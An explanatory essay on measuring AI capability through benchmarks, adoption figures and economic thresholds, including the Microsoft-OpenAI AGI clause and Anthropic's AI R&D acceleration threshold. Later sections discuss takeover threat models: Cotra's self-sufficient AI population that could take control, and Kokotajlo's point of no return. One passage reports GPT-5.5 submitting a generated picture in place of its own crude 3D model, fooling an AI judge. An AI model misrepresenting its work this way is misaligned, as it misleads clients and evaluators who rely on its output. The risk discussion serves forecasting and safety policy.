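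Rare disasters are harder to rule out. If an AI makes no serious errors in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For 96,000 payslips, that limit is one in 32,000. But the cases aren't independent, because all 20 companies use the same system. A change to one tax form might cause errors in every copy in the same month, whereas 20 human clerks would probably not all misread it.

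Some problems would appear only after wide adoption. Criminals have little reason to study a payroll system used by only 20 companies. If 20,000 companies used it, an email that tricked one copy into changing an employee's bank details might work on the rest. The organisers of a trial could pay people to attempt such frauds, but those people might not think of the trick that eventually worked. A small trial therefore can't fully establish that the AI could do payroll safely for the whole country.

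Thresholds that cover the whole economy are even harder to test. Researchers could test Alexander's threshold of 90% of knowledge work jobs by choosing occupations at random and running a trial for each. If an AI passed in 45 of 50 equally weighted occupations, the true share of occupations it could pass in could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. With 400 occupations, the margin would shrink to about three percentage points either way, but hardly anyone would pay for 400 trials that each last a year. Two people betting on the threshold would do better to name ten occupations in advance and agree on the terms for each.

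## What job tests and adoption figures show about ability

Researchers have looked for easier ways than year-long trials to test AI on real work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue for testing models directly because figures on adoption and economic growth come too late. A test can show what a model can do before many firms have tried it. The paper comes from OpenAI, which sells some of the models tested.

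GDPval appeared in the autumn of 2025, shortly before the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. On GDPval, the best model's work was at least as good as an experienced professional's almost half the time, but the best AI agent on the RLI completed only one project in forty. OpenAI's GPT-5 was tested on both and scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the RLI, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap.

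### Professional tasks with blind grading

To build GDPval, OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

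The published scores come from 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, beat or tied the human professional 47.6% of the time.

The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so Claude's lead may partly reflect how its documents looked.

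A model that loses a comparison may still have produced something usable. The researchers asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work, and they most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use, and about one piece in fifty could have done serious harm. A firm might therefore find the model useful for most of these tasks but still be unwilling to let it work unsupervised.

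Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a firm would save. Suppose a professional tries the model once, checks the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. If the model costs *M* to run, checking costs *R*, the model succeeds with probability *w*, and the professional's own work costs *H*, then the average cost of a task is

*C* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

A task cost $361 in a professional's time, and checking the model's work cost $86. Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, but it succeeded only 39% of the time. If a professional checks its work and redoes the task when it fails, the average cost is about $307, a saving of only 15%. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the same procedure would have cost about $402, more than having the professional do everything. A firm that knew exactly how good GPT-4o was would still have been right not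 to use it for this work.

### Complete freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses whole projects that people had already finished, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects from them, and kept 240 after checking that the instructions and files were complete. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five short animations. Another wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects had taken people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and had cost $633 on average.

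Three evaluators compared each AI's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether it followed the client's instructions at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, much more often than GDPval's graders did, although they spent only about 11 minutes on each judgement.

Evaluators could work quickly because many failures were obvious. Some agents handed in corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others made childlike drawings from basic geometric shapes, or pictures of a house whose appearance changed with the angle. The researchers expect evaluators to disagree more, and to need more time, as AI's work improves.

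Manus, the most successful agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six of the 240. The projects that agents completed included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

### Why the scores were so far apart

The table shows the main differences between the tests.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
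| Sample | 220 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio and designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Condition for success | Graders prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The type of output probably matters most. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) explain that the RLI favours multimedia work because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result in a web browser. AI models are generally weaker at such work than at text. The same requirement excluded back-end programming, which models tend to do well. GDPval, by contrast, consists mostly of research and writing.

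The length of the RLI's projects, which average 29 hours, is not a good explanation for the low scores. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer. But Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that models succeeded about as often on long RLI projects as on short ones. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

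Some of the failures may also have come from the test setup rather than the models. Brand and Burnham report that in the original RLI tests, agents had one hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software installed. Photoshop wouldn't run because the computers used Linux. But the organisers later allowed much more time and installed more software, and Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4% of the projects.

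Neither test measures whether a model can find out what a client wants, so an AI could get a perfect score on both and still be a poor employee. Both provide complete instructions at the start, and neither lets the model ask questions or respond to feedback. GDPval reports that GPT-5 did worse when given instructions cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find the data. The RLI also excludes work that requires a team or contact with a client.

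So GPT-5's two scores are compatible. It could often prepare a quote as well as an account manager, but it could hardly ever make an acceptable animation. Anyone who had seen only one score would have badly misjudged how much remote work AI could do.

### Scores in 2026

By the middle of 2026, the best score on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. Anthropic's Fable 5 holds that score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The sample is 240 projects, so Fable 5's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%, but chance can't explain the whole increase.

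A better test setup may account for some of the improvement. The Center for AI Safety now gives each model up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Because the organisers changed the setup and the models together, we can't tell how much each contributed. But an employer could provide the same setup, so the result still counts as something the system can do.

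Cost is a more serious limitation. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. It sometimes spent less, and a client who knew which projects suited it could avoid most of the failures. But a client who gave it projects at random and had to pay someone to check the results might save nothing.

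The organisers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D model in the right software, which current AI agents are bad at. Employers who judge AI by how finished its work looks could overrate it in the same way.

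When Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval in February 2026, the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. If ties count as good enough and checking still costs $86, a firm would pay about $180 per task, half what the professional alone would cost, plus the cost of running the model.

Newer models don't always do better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation of GDPval and rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was ahead on the company's general index. With that gap, judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took an average of 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have been stopping too early on work it could have done better. A firm could check this by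 telling Astra to keep going.

Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning and delegating it and checking the results, much as programmers who use AI agents already do.

### How much firms and workers use AI

Adoption figures can fill in some of what the tests leave out, because firms use AI with disorganised files and impatient customers, and can stop paying if it doesn't help. But most adoption figures are too coarse to show whether it helps.

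The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. That is slow compared with the sixfold increase on the RLI. However, the survey counts a firm as a user whether one person occasionally asks a chatbot for help or AI agents do most of its programming. A firm that already uses AI can therefore use far more of it without changing the Census figure. Much of the recent growth in AI companies' revenue may have come from existing customers increasing their use in this way.

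Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used more detailed data in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They compared two measures for each occupation. "Theoretical" exposure is the share of tasks that a language model could in principle help with, and they calculated "observed" exposure from how people use Claude at work. Theoretical exposure was 94% for computing and mathematical occupations and 90% for office and administrative ones. Observed exposure in computing and mathematics was only 33%, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*.

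The 94% comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. For some tasks, the model would also need software that nobody had built yet. These judgments are predictions about saving time, not test results, and an accountant whose task takes half as long still has to do the remaining work. Much of the gap between 94% and 33% could therefore exist even if everyone used AI wherever it could do the work.

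The observed figure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini instead of Claude. It also averages over very different jobs. The Decoder lists observed exposure of 74.5% for computer programmers, 70.1% for customer service representatives and 67.1% for data entry workers. About 30% of workers had none, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The figure for lifeguards probably reflects how little Claude can do for them, rather than their failure to notice its uses.

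The high figures are more informative. People repeatedly choose Claude for most of the kinds of work that programmers do, so it is probably useful for that work. The figures don't show that Claude could do the work without a programmer, since many of those conversations may have ended with the programmer correcting the result.

### The same ability under different laws

If the law keeps capable AI systems from being deployed, adoption should differ between places where the systems are equally good but the rules differ. Driverless taxis are a rough example, since Waymo offers them in Phoenix but New York's law forbids them.

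Office work is harder to compare in this way. GDPval covers real estate brokers, who need a licence, and editors, who don't. The licence restricts who may act as a broker, not whether a broker may use Claude to write a description of a house. Claude's usage data could therefore show brokers relying on it every day even if the law prevented AI from replacing any of them. Comparing the observed exposure of licensed and unlicensed occupations in which a model does equally well might miss this legal barrier.

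A better study would follow one occupation in two neighbouring states, one of which changes its rules. Suppose both states require a person to approve every insurance claim, and then one drops the requirement. If insurers there soon let software decide most claims while insurers in the other state do not, the requirement had been limiting the software's use. If nothing changes in either state, the software may not be good enough, or another barrier may remain.

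### When reluctance is no longer the obstacle

An employer can largely remove one barrier to using AI, workers' dislike of it, by ordering them to produce more with it. Any remaining limits are then easier to see. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies software developers at a company with a "2x mandate", an order meant to double their output. As its title indicates, the limit became the time people needed to review the code.

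To check whether hurried reviewers had let bad code through, the researchers looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week after a change labelled as AI-written than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a change that added a new feature. They were busier in general after using AI, and the paper's direct estimate of the extra bug fixing was only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

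This is mildly good news about the quality of the AI-written code, but it is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix repaired the same files. They also counted only fixes by the original developer, so they would have missed any bug that a colleague repaired. And developers may have given AI the easier changes. A company could avoid this last problem by choosing at random which changes AI writes.

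Demand for human review can also explain why more code doesn't lead to much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Yet software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

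Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. A standard formula shows what follows. If AI's contribution *A* and people's contribution *H* matter equally and both start at 1, then output with this elasticity is

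*Y* = [½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³]^(−1/3).

If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise output by no more than 26%, because people would still have to do their part. These figures depend heavily on the equal weights, which are only illustrative. If AI had a weight of 0.9 and people 0.1, the same increase in *A* would raise output by about 92%, still much less than 180%.

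Whether these bottlenecks count against AI's ability depends on why people are still needed. If reviewers keep finding serious mistakes, the AI can't yet produce software on its own. If they find almost nothing and review the code only because company policy requires it, the bottleneck comes from the policy and doesn't count against the AI's ability. A company could find out by letting AI release changes to unimportant internal tools without review and counting how often the tools break.

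Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Total usage is a poor measure of how well AI can program, because people have limited time for apps, and even excellent new ones may mostly take users from old ones.

### What follows when a system isn't adopted

Tests and adoption figures can be combined with Bayes' rule. Suppose that an unable system is certain not to be adopted, and that an able one has a probability *u* of still being unadopted after a given time. Here "adopted" means doing at least half of the work in question. If the odds that a system is able were *O* before anyone looked at adoption, then the odds after finding it unadopted are

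*O* × *u*.

At even odds, *O* is 1 and the probability of ability starts at 50%. On Alexander's estimates of the diffusion gap, *u* is 75% after three years, which lowers the probability to about 43%. After ten years *u* is 50%, which lowers it to 33%. If *u* is only 10%, the probability falls to 9%.

A good trial result raises an observer's starting confidence that a system can do the job. The last column of the table assumes a result good enough to raise that confidence to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

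| Chance that an able system would still be unadopted | Probability of ability, starting from 50% | Probability of ability, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the law forbids it everywhere) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% (Alexander, after three years) | 43% | 75% |
| 50% (Alexander, after ten years) | 33% | 67% |
| 10% (very fast diffusion) | 9% | 29% |

An observer who starts out 80% confident that the system is able should still think it probably is, unless *u* is below 25%. If the law forbids the system everywhere, its absence from the workplace is not evidence about its ability, so the observer should rely only on the trial.

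For a new model, *u* is close to 100% on almost any view. If Alexander's 25% chance of diffusion within three years is spread evenly over that time, the chance of diffusion in the first three months is only about 2%. Learning that a three-month-old model hasn't been adopted would then lower a 50% probability that it can do the job to 49.5%. Even Dwarkesh Patel, who expects firms to take on human-level AI much faster than they hire people, should allow time for firms to hear about the model and for its developer to find enough chips.

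Hospitals bought Epic's sepsis tool although it missed most cases, so the assumption that an unable system is never adopted is too strict. Suppose instead that an unable system has a 20% chance of being adopted and an able one a 50% chance. If the probability that a system is able starts at 50%, finding it unadopted should lower that probability only to about 38%, rather than to the 33% implied by the stricter assumption. Finding it adopted should raise the probability to about 71%, which is well short of proof.

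People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about today's AI because they disagree about *u*. Past cases can help them estimate it, provided they know from a test, rather than from sales, that the system could do the job. The RLI has started to supply such cases. In 2025, agents matched professional freelancers on a few logos and sound effects, and researchers could now track how quickly clients stop hiring people for similar work.

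Freelance platforms already have much of the data needed to estimate *u*. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, and the study doesn't show which of the affected jobs AI could have done alone. To estimate *u*, researchers would need to test AI on a sample of newly posted jobs, identify the kinds it does as well as freelancers, and count how many clients are still paying a person for them three years later.

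## Thresholds that use real-world effects on purpose

Some contracts, forecasts and safety policies use a real-world effect of AI as the threshold itself, rather than as evidence of ability. One reason is that a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test, but can't easily get a million firms to keep paying for it. Governments also already count jobs, wages and output, so Freddie deBoer could offer his bet without defining AGI. And effects are often what people care about. A finance minister worried about income tax revenue wants to know how many people AI has put out of work, not how many it could. A threshold based on uptake is circular only if someone uses it to explain the uptake.

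### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would raise money by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". For years, the companies' agreement included a clause ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The companies therefore needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached that point, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague.

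In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. According to documents that OpenAI gave its investors, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus calls this definition absurd, because by the same standard Apple's iPhones achieved AGI long ago.

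The test deserves his ridicule as an account of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a condition for payment. OpenAI had a motive to declare AGI early, since Microsoft would then lose its rights. The profit test prevented OpenAI from doing so until its systems were good enough to earn investors the return it had promised them. The contract would have worked the same way if it had called the condition "repayment" and never mentioned intelligence.

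Another problem is that the reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits. A system could in principle have qualified before it had earned anything, so somebody would have had to forecast its earnings. That forecast would have been open to dispute, as judgements in a test of ability are, and the result would still have depended on the market. For example, a system that brought in $60 billion a year and cost $40 billion a year to run would generate $100 billion of profit in five years. If a rival's new model forced OpenAI to cut its prices by a quarter without attracting more customers, profit would fall to $5 billion a year, and reaching $100 billion would take twenty years.

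In October 2025 Microsoft announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models developed after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer cut Microsoft off from them.

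It is sensible to let a panel decide, because OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft would lose. But having a panel doesn't settle what the experts should look for, and Microsoft's announcement didn't define AGI. In a February 2026 joint statement quoted by Willison, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

The companies changed the agreement again two months later. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, though other companies could now have one too. The announcement, which Microsoft also published, doesn't mention AGI. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no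 longer applies, and reports that The Verge reached the same conclusion.

The replacement still contains an uptake threshold, since OpenAI's payments end early if they reach the cap. An accountant can check whether the payments have reached it, and nobody has to decide whether a machine is as intelligent as a person. If the original clause was meant to give investors a limited return, the companies probably should have written it this way from the start.

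#### Nadella's 10% growth

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested 10% annual growth in the world economy as a benchmark for AGI. At that rate output doubles in about seven years, compared with 23 years at a more usual 3%. No company could meet this benchmark just by declaring that it had. METR, citing a report from February 2025, lists it among the definitions of AGI that depend on economic effects.

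To raise world economic growth from 3% to Nadella's benchmark of 10%, AI would have to add more than $8 trillion of output in the first year alone, which would require firms to use it in most countries and industries. Nobody could fake that growth with a demonstration. But if half the world's governments banned a system that could do every office job, growth might never reach 10% despite the system's ability. Anyone who applied the benchmark to a single country would also have to show that AI caused the growth, since China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades without it.

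### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

A forecaster may want a threshold that includes deployment. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, thinks the term AGI has become too vague to be worth arguing about. At the start of 2026, she proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, forecasting a "completely self-sufficient AI population" instead. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they need, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will by early 2036.

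The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Being able to do all this would not be enough, because if people were still running the power plants when they died, the AIs might not build robots quickly enough to take over. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-making equipment to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because that would make production faster and cheaper. She is sceptical that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, and she says that strong disagreement on this point is an important disagreement about the future of AI.

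There is some evidence that AI companies adopt their own products quickly. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from effectively nothing at the start of 2026 to 26%.

Mines and power plants are another matter. Cotra points out that the AI industry isn't a highly regulated, consumer-facing one, which is truer of a software laboratory than of an electricity grid. Her milestone also requires the whole chain of production to be automated, so the slowest link sets the date. Suppose the chain has ten links, and each has an independent 90% chance of being automated within two years of the necessary ability. The chance that all ten meet the deadline is

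0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The links aren't independent. Cotra suggests AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers, and she expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the chain already. Even so, her two-year limit requires almost every link to take less than two years.

A single date can also hide the disagreement that Cotra wants to bring out. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to have the abilities in 2033 and to be running the whole chain two years later, while another expects the abilities in 2028 and a delay of seven years. Both will answer "2035", although their dates for the abilities are five years apart. Asking each forecaster for the date of the abilities and the length of the delay would show this.

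Including deployment also wouldn't make the milestone easy to observe. Cotra expects an ambiguous period when robots and AIs do most of the work, people still do some tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. A test in which AIs ran a chip factory and its power supply for a year without people wouldn't show that they could continue for a century.

She says that nobody should wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient before introducing safeguards. AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone without destroying itself, but she thinks it might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work.

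### Kokotajlo's argument about GDP

Economic growth may also come too late to be a useful alarm. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people forecasting dangerous AI should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. He compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperatures.

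Suppose the abilities that speed up growth arrive in year *G* and take *g* years to affect GDP, while the abilities that lead to a point of no return arrive in year *P* and take *p* years to do so. Growth gives a warning only if

*G* + *g* < *P* + *p*.

If AI became able to transform the economy in 2030 but took five years to do it, growth would accelerate in 2035. If dangerous abilities arrived in 2032 and took only a year to have their effect, the point of no return would come in 2033. Growth would then accelerate two years after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning, even though the economically useful abilities arrived first.

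Kokotajlo gives several reasons why *g* might be longer than *p*. AI has to be cheaper than people to replace them throughout the economy, whereas a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant system. New products take time because they need testing and new factories, but power can be seized quickly, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a forum post, raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from improving industries such as housing and medicine, in which case very powerful AI might not make everybody rich.

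His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already clear whose culture would dominate the world. Yet world output still seems to have been growing on the same trend as in antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and he accepts that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. The analogy is also an argument against using GDP, not against using real-world effects in general, since people in Mexico knew the Spanish had arrived without needing output statistics. In one of his scenarios, profitable uses of weaker AI alarm everyone well before growth accelerates. An effect measured closer to where AI is developed might therefore give an earlier warning than GDP.

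### Two tests for AI that does AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold based on real-world effects. The threshold is for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The risk is that AI could help to develop better AI faster than people can make the new systems safe. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reported Anthropic's tests of the model, addressed both ability and effect. It found that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and that it didn't cross the acceleration threshold.

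The two tests can give different results. A model that helped every researcher get twice as much done could double the pace without being able to replace anyone. But a model able to replace the researchers would not affect the pace until the company used it.

#### Judging whether a model could replace researchers

It is hard to judge whether an AI can substitute for human workers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's earlier conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do its researchers' jobs. That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who might have overestimated or underestimated the model. METR also points out that a test for full automation can miss a large speedup in research that comes before it.

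Anthropic made it less important to judge correctly whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, by taking a precaution either way. In its sabotage risk report for the model, Anthropic restated its commitment to meet the reporting standard for a higher level of research ability with every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It had made that commitment "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of what the models could do. If Opus 4.6 was in fact below the threshold, the company did some unnecessary paperwork.

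#### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic also measures how much its researchers use Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously.

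The index measures deployment, and does not by itself tell us how much faster research has become. Suppose the 26% took researchers no time at all and everything else took as long as before. They would finish in 74% of the time, which makes them 1.35 times as fast. If they also did the 64% on which Claude collaborates 1.5 times as fast, the speedup would be

1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.64 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.9.

But if supervising Claude took as long as doing the work, there would be no speedup. The ratings are also uncertain. Anthropic compiled them from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

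#### Measuring the acceleration

The acceleration should show up in how quickly the models improve. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

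"Most" is important here, because the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If AI accounts for 70% of the extra speed, its contribution is

1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.63,

which is well below a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, the same 70% would give 2.26, which is above it. So the effect is not simply there to be counted, because someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, but those figures came from informal polls and interviews, and the models were not improving anything like 12 times as fast.

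Reasonable people interpret this evidence differently. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of METR's report, which makes it harder for others to check.

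#### Warning after the fact

Measuring a doubling in the pace of progress can't give advance warning of it, because by the time a full year of data shows the doubling, the company has already made two years' worth of progress in that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded in November that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted the general problem in a filing for its planned sale of shares, saying that it hadn't always noticed significant accelerations immediately and might miss them in future.

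On 10 November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the doubling threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the new version of the filing, where the company says it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says that this model hasn't met the threshold but calls that assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both documents can be right, because the system card assesses one model, while the filing is a forecast about the company's research as a whole.

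Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for a year of doubled progress. But it gave up much of the advantage of using effects as thresholds, because outsiders can't measure an acceleration that hasn't happened yet. They have to trust the company's judgement of what its next models will be able to do, much as they would with a threshold based on ability. A company selling shares may also have mixed motives for such an announcement, because disclosing the risk also lets it tell investors that its research is going very well.

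### Choosing between ability and effects

The choice between thresholds based on real-world effects and thresholds based on ability should depend on whether people can still repair the harm once they see it. Someone who steals a dangerous model can keep using it after its developer improves security, so the improvement has to come before the model is worth stealing. If the safeguards take six months to build and the pace of development has doubled, models will improve in those six months as much as they used to in a year. Thresholds meant to warn of harm or prevent it therefore need to be based on ability and set low enough to leave time to build the safeguards.

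A low threshold will sometimes cause false alarms, and a developer might delay a useful product because 16 employees overestimated a model. It can limit the harm by starting with less disruptive precautions, such as a more thorough risk report, and keeping more disruptive ones for stronger evidence. Missing an ability can be much worse, but a developer can reduce that danger by testing whether a model speeds up research before it can fully replace researchers. For example, before giving everyone a new model, it could randomly assign some research projects to teams with the new model and others to teams with the old one.

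Payments can usually wait for a real-world effect. If OpenAI owes its investors a share of its revenue, they lose little by waiting until accountants have counted it, and both sides can check the figure. Most labour policy can wait too, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, because a government can pay benefits when people lose their jobs. If it paid benefits whenever a laboratory announced a capable model, it would spend money on workers whose employers had no plans to replace them. A government that waits for job losses still needs to design the programme beforehand, since a new benefits system may take years to set up.

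Effects are also the best check on forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate suggests that this was too low, regardless of what anyone thought the models could do. Developers should also use effects to check their own tests of ability. If a company's staff say that its models are nowhere near replacing researchers, but the pace of progress doubles, the company should suspect that it has been testing for the wrong ability.

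Some plans need both kinds of threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their longer timelines for AI if systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first is a threshold of ability that testers could check before a model's release, while the second depends on use. If "substantially automates" means "leads" on Anthropic's index, and Anthropic's share keeps rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass one half around February 2027.
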